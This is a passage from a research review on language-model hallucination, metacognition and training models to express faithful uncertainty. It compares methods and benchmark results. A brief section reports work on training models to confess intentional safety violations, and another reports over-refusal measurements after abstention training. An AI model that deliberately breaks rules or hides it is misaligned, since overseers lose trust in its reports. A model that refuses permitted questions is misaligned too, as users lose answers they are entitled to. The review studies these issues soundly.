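| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma became much better at recognizing invented terms, while Llama barely changed. Both models gained less than one point on factual texts about real subjects. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of runs, but they are too small to matter much to a user. They also come from a single team and two small models.

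The method caused little over-refusal. When the questions contained only real terms, explicit refusals rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but the models also ignored the terms less often, so the share of substantive answers increased. Safety scores fell significantly in the base models. The drop was smaller and not significant in the models that had already had safety training, so Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel expect later safety training to repair it.

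An invented term looks unfamiliar, so a model can pass this test by checking whether it recognizes the words. That check would not have prevented Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy, because it recognized his name. This may explain why a 25-point gain on invented terms came with so little improvement on real subjects. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is also unclear whether a model's behavior on invented concepts predicts how it handles rare real ones.

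### Training models to confess

Joglekar and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to answer and then "confess" what they did wrong. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not transfer to hallucinations.

Yona and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can represent. A model that deliberately breaks a rule has information about the rule and what it did, so an honest report only has to reveal that information. A model that gives a wrong birthday may have no internal information that the date is wrong. They conclude that developers can't train a model to report errors it can't internally represent.

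This explanation is plausible, but the failure to transfer could have other causes. If a model is trained to confess only to broken rules, it gets no feedback on which of its factual claims were false, and it may never learn to use the signals it has about its errors. A confession also usually requires a definite admission, but a model's information about its errors is often a matter of degree, as when it is 60% sure of a date.

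The Brier penalty comes closer to a direct test, because it gives the model feedback on every factual error and lets it express partial doubt. Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way could report some of its errors on unfamiliar trivia, so it had some information about when it was wrong. That information was weakest on obscure facts, where reporting errors would be most useful.

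## The proposal that missing metacognition is central, 2025 to 2026

Training can teach a model to decline to answer or to state lower confidence, but it helps least with obscure facts. Some researchers infer that the underlying fault is a lack of metacognition. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, make the strongest claim: "The essence of hallucination lies in the absence of metacognition in LLMs". Yona and colleagues make a more modest and detailed case. They suspect that models may never fully separate their true answers from their false ones, and propose that models at least report how unsure they are.

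Wang and colleagues present their claim as an emerging consensus among experts, but the support they cite is weak. One of the three works they cite, Gekhman and colleagues' study of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, found that such training leads to more false answers but did not measure self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues' main contribution is a way of measuring metacognition.

### Separating metacognition from knowledge

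A model's confidence scores tend to look better on easy questions than on hard ones, so a measure such as AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Wang and colleagues try to remove this influence with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions on uncertain evidence:

1. The model answers questions with two options, A and B, and gives a confidence for each answer.
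2. The researchers calculate how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. This quantity, *d*, equals z(share of B questions answered "B") − z(share of A questions answered "B"), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.
3. They calculate the *d* that a model with perfect metacognition would need to produce the same pattern of confidence.
4. They divide the needed *d* by the actual one. A score of 1 means that the model's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind its answers.

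For example, a model that gets 84% of both kinds of question right has a *d* of 1 − (−1) = 2. If a model with perfect metacognition could produce the same confidence pattern with a *d* of 1.2, the score is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested three older models on eight sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and business ethics. The table gives average scores for three ways of obtaining the models' confidence.

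| Source of the confidence score | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| The model states its confidence in several candidate answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Stronger models scored higher, but how confidence was measured mattered at least as much. GPT-3.5 scored higher when its confidence was estimated from repeated answers than GPT-4 did when it stated its own confidence. None of the scores is close to zero, so "absence" is too strong a word: even these models had some metacognition.

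The scores barely changed between subjects. For GPT-3.5's stated confidence, all eight lay between 0.319 and 0.328, and Wang and colleagues take this as proof that their method removes the effect of difficulty. They report that AUROC varied far more, with a standard deviation equal to 73% of its mean. That figure is hard to believe, because it would be below 40% if every AUROC lay between 0.5 and 1.

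The evidence linking metacognition scores to hallucination is also weak. In nine combinations of model and confidence method, higher scores went with better decisions about when to abstain. But GPT-4 is better than Llama 2 at most things, and a more accurate confidence score almost automatically improves abstention, so the result doesn't show that poor metacognition causes hallucination.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied a very similar ratio to newer models. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With at least 10,000 sentences per task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Mistral's ratio differed by up to 0.20 between tasks, so Wang and colleagues' near-constant scores may not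 be typical.

AUROC rose and fell with the models' skill at each task. In one comparison, Mistral on one task had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on another. This happens because the evidence behind an answer limits how accurate confidence in it can be. Under the bell-curve model, someone with perfect metacognition would have an AUROC of only about 0.66 if they got 69% of two-choice questions right, and about 0.80 if they got 84% right.

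A middling AUROC can therefore come from good metacognition applied to poor evidence. These tasks don't require a model to recall facts. Servajean and Servajean say their experiments do not address hallucination, but they describe a hallucination as partly a "metacognitive error", because the model conveys high confidence despite its uncertainty.

### Human and machine metacognition

The psychologists Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find several similarities between models and people. Both tend to be overconfident. In one study that gave them the same task, their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both can improve with training. Modern models also interpret phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" much as people do.

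Confidence may also have a similar source in people and models. One psychological theory holds that people feel sure of an answer when the possible answers that come to mind agree. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to a model's repeated answers, though engineers developed it independently of the theory.

People and models differ in how they evaluate their own answers. In people, confidence seems to depend on a second representation, which evaluates the one that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters think models may not form such a representation unless prompted to. Models are also worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when they interpret an uncertain statement. Researchers don't yet know how far a model's metacognition in one subject carries over to others. In people, some metacognitive processes seem to be shared between subjects and others specific to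 one.

This comparison doesn't support the idea that models hallucinate because they completely lack something people have. People also make errors they are sure of. But someone asked for a stranger's birthday will usually say they don't know it, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's.

### Memory of where a fact came from

*Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (Park, 2026) proposes an explanation for this difference. In humans, explicit memory depends on the hippocampus and can store an event, with its time and place, after a single experience. Implicit memory builds habits and skills through repetition. Park argues that language models have only implicit memory. Their weights change slightly with each training example, in response to prediction errors, and a prompt triggers a response much as a red light triggers a driver to brake.

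On this view, a model can't tell what it knows because it has no record of learning it. A person who remembers reading a date in an obituary can judge how far to trust it, and has reason to hesitate if they remember no source. A language model has only a probability for each next token. Park regards hallucination as an expected by-product of this, and gives the same explanation for why a model may change its answer when a question changes slightly.

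Park identifies something that models lack but doesn't test whether adding it would reduce hallucination. People can tell that they know many facts without remembering where they learned them. Models have some of this ability too. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) and the familiarity features in Gemma and Claude both carry information about what a model knows, without any memory of sources.

The wider claim is also hard to test. Developers add reported failures to their training data, so a later success can't show that a model has gained explicit memory. Park suggests leaving a skill out of training. If a model that had seen no multiplication problems could multiply after learning addition and the definition of multiplication, that would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Such a test would reveal little about whether the model can recognize an invented birthday.

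### Learning more facts or recognizing the gaps

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yona and colleagues use the term "knowledge boundary" for the line between the facts a model can produce reliably and those it can't. Larger models, more data and better training have moved this boundary outwards. Yona and colleagues argue that most past gains in factual accuracy came from moving the boundary, and few from models getting better at recognizing where it lies.

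This is plausible, but they don't compare successive models in a way that separates the two kinds of progress. OpenAI's small models are a counterexample. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but it was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini, because it was better at choosing which questions to answer.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that it is inherently difficult for models to recognize the boundary of their knowledge. They cite the theorems of Xu, Kalai, Kalavasis and their colleagues, but these do not rule out a model that declines when it doesn't know. They also note that probes fail on new kinds of question and that models make some errors with high certainty. Their main evidence is the range of AUROCs in published studies. For example, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached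 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain the kind of obscure facts that models often invent.

They call this shortfall the discrimination gap, and argue that good calibration has hidden it. Good discrimination and good calibration don't always occur together. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about medical images. One confidence method was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones for 11 of the models, but among the worst calibrated for several.

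### What it costs to remove errors

To estimate the loss caused by the gap, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right. They drew confidence scores for right answers from Beta(1.8, 1), which is weighted towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from Beta(1, 1.3), which is weighted towards low values. The two distributions overlap heavily, with an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come only from the overlap.

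As the simulated model's confidence threshold for answering rises, it withholds right answers as well as wrong ones, a loss that Yona and colleagues call a "utility tax". To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the tax is about 28%, and at 0.95 it is below 5%. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
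|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without declining | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 12.2% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 8.5% |
| 0.95 | more than 712 | 50 | fewer than 238 | less than 6.6% |

In their appendix, they define the error rate as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. An answer from the model with an AUROC of 0.71 therefore still has a 12% chance of being wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise warns against confusing the chance of giving a wrong answer with the error rate among the answers given.

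The second target is much harder to meet. With the distributions that Yona and colleagues used, a model that kept errors to 5% of the answers it gave could answer only 21 of the 1,000 questions, 20 of them correctly. It would withhold 97% of its correct answers.

But this result depends on the shape of the distributions, not just on the AUROC. Suppose another model also gets 750 questions right and 250 wrong. It is more confident in 315 of its right answers, or 42%, than in any of its other answers, and its confidence in the rest doesn't help separate right from wrong. Its AUROC is 0.42 + 0.58 ÷ 2 = 0.71, the same as before, yet it can give 315 right answers with no errors. Many real models may be partly like this, since they have learned some facts very well. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, because a single AUROC doesn't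 show how many right answers are lost at a particular error rate.

Results from real models suggest that the tax is substantial but often smaller than 52%. In Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment, declining to answer when two answers disagreed removed 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, removing the same share of wrong answers would also remove about 38% of the right ones. Gemini's result is close to the expected result at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found.

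### The empty corner

Yona and colleagues also plot published results for leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The plot compares the share of all questions each model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. These are equal for a model that never declines, so it lies on the diagonal. Most of the models are close to this line. A few decline often, which makes their attempted answers more accurate but places them further left, because they get fewer questions right overall. No model is in the top right corner, where it would answer nearly every question correctly.

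They interpret the empty corner as showing the discrimination gap, but missing knowledge would also leave it empty. A model that knew half the facts and could perfectly recognize which half would answer 50% of the questions and make no errors. It would appear at the middle of the top edge and would have to learn the other half of the facts to reach the corner.

The plot is also a weak test of whether models have to give up right answers. Each point is a different model, and some models can answer more questions correctly than others. A model may be on the left because it declines many questions it could have answered correctly or because it can answer fewer correctly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how readily a single model declines and record how its right and wrong answers change.

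### Reporting uncertainty instead of removing it

If models can't separate truth from error well enough, Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model should word each answer with as much confidence as it has internally. They measure internal confidence by asking the same question many times:

confidence in an answer = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict it

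A second language model estimates how confident the wording sounds, as the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone. The score is then

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how confident the wording sounds and the model's confidence

One example is a model that names one station 60% of the time when asked where *To Serve and Protect* debuted. If it states that station as fact, a reader may take the claim to be certain, in which case the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If it adds a hedge that readers interpret as a 60% chance, the faithfulness is 1, whether or not the station is right.

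Matching a model's wording to its own confidence should be easier than avoiding errors, because it doesn't require the model to be right about the world. Yona and colleagues call it a "fully observable, closed-loop problem", since everything needed to compute the confidence is in the model's weights. A developer could even do it from outside the model, by sampling ten answers and adding a hedge when they disagree, though this would take about ten times as much computation.

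Whether a model can do this in a single response is less certain, because it has to anticipate answers it isn't giving. Earlier results are encouraging. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict how often it would give certain kinds of answer, and Orgad and colleagues used probes on the hidden states of a single answer to identify questions that drew many different answers. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might only imitate the style, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Such a model would hedge about Josh Batson but confidently name the wrong paper for the better-known Andrej Karpathy.

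A model can also score perfectly for faithfulness when its confidence is unjustified. If post-training has taught it to give its most common answer every time, its measured confidence is 100%, and stating that station as plain fact counts as perfectly faithful. Lowering the temperature would have the same effect. A faithful hedge is therefore useful only if the model's internal confidence is a reasonable guide to the truth. Yona and colleagues list preserving the original uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

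### Is a hedged error still a hallucination?

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so an appropriate hedge turns a hallucination into what they call a useful hypothesis. They illustrate the benefit with answers in which a calibrated model has 60% confidence. A model that must avoid all errors has to withhold 100 such answers, including the 60 that are right, but it can give all 100 if it hedges them.

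*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is a review that sorts papers by how they define hallucination. Some papers count any factual error, some count only confident errors, and others define hallucination as inconsistency or unfaithfulness. Changing the definition can therefore lower a model's hallucination rate even if its answers stay the same.

The proposal would be a mere change of name if the hedges told users nothing. The simulation shows what they could gain. Suppose the model with an AUROC of 0.71 hedges the 590 answers it would otherwise withhold:

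| Wording | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| Hedged | 390 | 200 | 66% |

The model still gives every right answer, and it attaches a warning to 200 of its 250 errors. A reader can catch most of the errors by checking 590 answers, instead of the 1,000 they would have to check if the model stated everything with equal confidence.

But hedging doesn't remove the trade-off, contrary to what Yona and colleagues claim, because the user still has to decide whether to rely on the answer. A pharmacist who can't verify a hedged answer has to ignore it, and so loses the same 390 right answers that the more cautious model would have withheld. Someone preparing a pub quiz can use them all. The advantage over abstention is that each user can decide, whereas a model that declines has to make the same choice for everyone.

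The 50 plain errors remain, because metacognition in this sense doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood well. Yona and colleagues call errors that a model is genuinely confident about "honest mistakes", and think that only teaching the model more facts can correct them. They still count these errors as hallucinations under the new definition. Better hedging might make them more harmful, because users who learn that the model usually warns them when it is unsure have more reason to trust what it states plainly.

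Another objection is that people prefer confident answers. Steyvers and Peters point out that developers train models on people's preferences, which are biased against responses that express uncertainty. Non-experts may also be more easily swayed by superficial features, such as an answer's length. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing, and that in a longer text a model can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest. This would make hedges less annoying, but a company that trains its model on users' ratings would still have a reason to remove them from factual answers.

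### Is the limit permanent?

The published AUROCs show how well certain methods worked on certain models, so they don't set a limit on what is possible. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the other values that Yona and colleagues give are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. There is also no general barrier to a program identifying which questions it can answer, since one that looks up answers in a list can do this exactly. Any lasting limit would have to come from the way neural networks store facts, and nobody has proved that such a limit exists.

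Training can raise AUROC considerably. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to state its confidence on exam questions, mathematics and trivia. On new questions, its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 for exam questions, from 0.61 to 0.74 for mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.73 for trivia. On subjects outside the training, it rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for medicine but only from 0.55 to 0.58 for law. Training on mathematics alone slightly lowered AUROC on trivia. Even after these gains, the values were near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues describe, far below the 0.95 at which the tax becomes negligible.

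The abstract on the conference's website contains a more cautious version of the conjecture, in which removing all hallucinations requires frequent abstention "in the absence of strong ability to separate correct from incorrect answers". This conditional claim is hard to dispute, and it leaves open whether models will acquire that ability. The newest scores on factual tests are relevant because a model that made far fewer errors while keeping most of its right answers would be evidence against the stronger version of the conjecture.

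Some researchers expect better probes to find the ability in a model's hidden states. Yona and colleagues reply that the search is worthwhile and might ease the trade-off, but they think it assumes a universal representation of truth that covers every obscure fact, and they doubt that one exists.

That assumption is stronger than the search requires. To decline to state an unknown birthday, a model needs only a signal that it is guessing, not a general ability to tell true from false. Faithful uncertainty requires much the same signal. Detecting errors can therefore be as hard as the conjecture claims, and reporting uncertainty as feasible, only if many errors occur without any internal sign of uncertainty.

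Yona and colleagues also argue that their proposal would not slow work on factual accuracy, because companies already have strong incentives to build more knowledgeable models. In newer areas, such as questions about images, adding knowledge can still bring large gains. Each new fact removes an error or a needless hedge, and for the questions that remain, the model can use wording that reflects its uncertainty. They extend the same argument to models with search engines, since these models need to know when to look something up.

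## Training models to state their confidence in words, 2024 to 2026

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a measure of faithfulness, meaning whether a model words its answers as confidently as it should. Later work has mostly followed this measure. An answer's score is 1 minus the gap between how sure its wording sounds and how consistently the model gives that answer.

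### Scoring a hedge

In the 2024 study, each model answered a question once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then 20 more times to test its consistency. A second language model, the judge, scored how sure the first answer sounded (its decisiveness) and checked which of the 20 new answers contradicted it.

Suppose we ask a model for the date of an event and sample ten answers. Six are 3 July and four are other dates, so the model's confidence in 3 July is 0.6.

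| Wording | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 3 July" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "I think it was 3 July" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Probably 3 July, but I am not sure" | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "It might be 3 July, but that is mostly a guess" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The judge's instructions include an example that rates "I think" at 0.8. The other decisiveness scores are plausible guesses.

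A simple average of faithfulness over many questions would favour confident models, because a model that never hedges has a faithfulness equal to its confidence. If its confidence averaged 0.9, it would score 0.9. In the 2024 study, the researchers therefore sort answers into ten confidence bands and weight each band equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they use as their baseline.

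That baseline is too low for judging whether hedges are informative. If a model worded every answer as a fifty-fifty guess, the gap would be close to 0.5 for its most and least consistent answers and close to zero for those in the middle. The average gap would be 0.25, so the model would score 0.75 even though readers could not use its hedges to work out which answers to doubt. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 just by hedging more. To rule this out, researchers also have to check that the model's wording becomes more confident as its answers become more consistent.

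### How models do without special training

The 2024 study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. One of them, PopQA, asks about many obscure people and works, such as who directed a little-known film. With an ordinary prompt, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they didn't hedge at all. When the prompt asked them to hedge if they were unsure, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and most scores stayed below 0.6. The added hedges were only weakly related to confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that kept changing.

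*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each set. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Some of the lowest scores may be due to confidence bands that contained few or no answers. Later studies reduce this problem by averaging only over the range of confidence that a model uses.

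The judge is another source of error. Liu and colleagues found that scores from the original method of measuring decisiveness correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges. Even their revised version reached only 0.67, so small score differences between models mean little.

More recent models have improved only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over ten tests of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5. On PopQA, GPT-5 scored 0.50. All four scores are below the 0.75 that uniform hedging can achieve, even though the models were given MetaFaith's specially designed prompts.

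### MetaFaith: prompts about metacognition

MetaFaith changes a model's instructions without training it. A strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a system prompt for the model under test. The most effective type of prompt describes the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, and gives examples of hedging language. To check whether the exact wording mattered, Liu and colleagues generated 20 prompts of each type.

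The prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. The researchers also tried prompts that kept the hedging examples but left out the description of metacognition. The table gives the results on PopQA for prompts written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
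| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues consider the metacognitive description crucial, but the hedging examples alone produced about half to four-fifths of the gain. No model scored above 0.75, so more frequent hedging could explain much of the gain.

MetaFaith is reported to largely preserve accuracy, but in the 2026 study it lowered average accuracy from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% for Qwen3 8B.

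### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead trained models on their own answers with suitable hedges added. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, had used a similar method to make hedges match how often answers were right. Eikema and colleagues wanted the hedges to match the model's consistency, so they needed questions but no correct answers:

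1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. For each answer, software calculates the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. A table converts this share into a hedge. For example, anything above 55% and up to 70% becomes "likely", and anything above 90% becomes "certain".
4. Another model rewrites the answer to include the hedge.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the rewritten answers, including the less common ones, so that it learns to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

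In the date example, each answer of "3 July" agrees with five of the other nine answers, or 56%, so it becomes "It is likely that it was 3 July".

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 13 billion weights. On new PopQA questions, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. The largest model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 for faithfulness on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points on PopQA, 3.3 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA.

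The hedges can be strange, however, because the table converts any confidence of 10% or less into "impossible". If the model gives 9 July only once in ten samples, it learns to answer "It is impossible that it was 9 July". After training, the 13-billion-weight OLMo described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of PopQA questions. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. Such a reply is a roundabout "I don't know", and it might lead a user to rule out a name that has a small chance of being right. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, because a response that contains the correct name counts as right even if it calls that name impossible.

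The method also did less well when other researchers tested it. In the 2026 study's tests on a wider range of tasks, the method raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3 8B. Llama's accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen's dropped from 55% to 38%.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues' 2026 method trains a model to state a numerical confidence after each sentence. It mainly rewards faithfulness, but also rewards right answers, confidence that matches the truth, and correct formatting. The Brier-score reward, by contrast, only compares stated confidence with the truth.

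The model also has to judge how well it has done. It predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the software compares this prediction with the actual share:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of several responses to the same question, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. Suppose a response is scored four times and judged faithful three times, a share of 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, *Z* is 1 and the advantage is multiplied by 2. If it predicted 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the advantage is multiplied by 1.75. Training therefore gives slightly more weight to good responses that the model has judged accurately.

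The researchers trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions. Half were the questions where, by the model's own estimate, its wording best matched its confidence, and the other half were those where the match was worst. A separate model can then turn the confidence numbers into hedges suited to a particular audience. The table gives averages over ten tests, most of them unlike the training questions.

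| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without *Z* | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with *Z* | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
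| With *Z*, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With *Z*, both models scored well above 0.75. On PopQA, their stated confidence also tracked their consistency at every level, which uniform hedging could not produce. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model report how stable its answers are.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from self-judgement. For Llama, adding *Z* raised faithfulness by 0.07. Qwen's gain was much larger, but partly because the version trained without *Z* did badly, scoring 0.75 on PopQA and only 0.20 on a test of recognizing hallucinations. It is surprising that a modest change in weighting would fix this, so another team needs to repeat the result. The higher accuracy doesn't come from *Z*, since the rewards included one for right answers and accuracy rose about as much without *Z*.

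### What readers gain

A model can learn to express its confidence faithfully without making fewer errors. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 13B named the right answer on 23.6% of PopQA questions and stated nearly everything as fact. Afterwards it named the right answer on 21.9%, but described only 1.8% of its answers as certain. The fine-tuned model therefore hallucinated slightly more often if every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but far less often if only confident errors count.

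Whether users benefit depends on how they react to the hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of the participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Yona and colleagues (2024) cite this experiment as evidence that hedging can reduce overreliance.

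Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more likely to be right. When the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

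These experiments support using hedges that indicate when a model is likely to be wrong, but they don't show that people would choose a chatbot that hedges over one that doesn't. In the MetaFaith study, human raters preferred responses produced with MetaFaith 83% of the time, but the alternatives came from a model that had also been asked to express uncertainty.

People also interpret the same hedge differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that this variation is substantial and suggests representing each hedge by a range of probabilities instead of one average. A response scored as perfectly faithful for an average reader may still mislead someone who takes "likely" to mean 90%. Stating a percentage avoids this problem, and Eikema and colleagues found that a version of their model that predicted a number was slightly more faithful than those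 that used words.

### Faithful confidence in a falsehood

If a model gives the same wrong date every time, adding "but I am not sure" would help the reader but lower the faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence in their 2024 paper, using the example of a model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training text and has high confidence in it. A hedge would misrepresent that confidence, so the faithful response is to assert the theory plainly. Eikema and colleagues likewise warn that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

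Faithfulness and calibration can therefore diverge. In the MetaFaith study, a model's faithfulness on a set of questions was usually only weakly related to how well its confidence matched the truth. To limit this problem, the 2026 method includes a reward for confidence that matches the truth. But a reward can correct a false belief only if the developer has the right answer, and a developer who has it could also teach the model the fact.

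### Sensing uncertainty or copying its style

A model could score high on faithfulness by hedging whenever it sees a rare name, a kind of imitation that Yona, Geva and Matias warn about. Models tend to be inconsistent about obscure people, so these hedges would often be appropriate, especially on PopQA.

Some reasoning models seem to learn to sound doubtful by copying their training text, without becoming less confident. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The fine-tuned versions hesitated and questioned themselves more. On graduate-level science questions, fine-tuning lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46 but raised its confidence, measured from hidden states and token probabilities, from 0.84 to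 0.89.

Another possible explanation is that token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and a phrase such as "Wait, let me check" can be highly predictable even when the model is unsure of the solution. Gani and colleagues also found that, across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure of confidence based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with one based on the consistency of resampled steps. The same wording can therefore look faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. MetaFaith-style prompts made almost no difference to these models' faithfulness by any of the three measures used.

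A model that can detect its own uncertainty might still use hedges differently from most people, for instance by saying "probably" where they would say "possibly". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore estimated what each hedge meant for each model. The models ranked hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but did not reliably use different hedges for different levels of confidence.

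Better tests would separate a model's uncertainty from visible cues such as the rarity of a name. Researchers could choose pairs of equally obscure names, where the model answers consistently about one and inconsistently about the other. If it relies on rarity, it will hedge both answers equally. They could also train a second, similar model to predict the first one's consistency from the same questions and answers. If its predictions were as accurate as the first model's hedges, the hedges would not require access to the first model's state. Song and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study introspection about grammar.

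A stricter test would change what the model knows while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model hedges about both the birthday and the birthplace of an obscure person. Researchers could train it on unhedged text that gives only the birthday, then ask both questions again. If its hedges reflect its own uncertainty, it should become confident about the birthday and keep hedging about the birthplace. If it stops hedging about both, it is probably responding to the name, which training has made more familiar.

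## What current models score, with and without search

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Outsiders can't repeat them on leading commercial models, but they can count how many questions those models get right, get wrong or decline to answer. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which tests models without search and deducts a point for each wrong answer, now has about a year of these results.

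### Scores on the first question set

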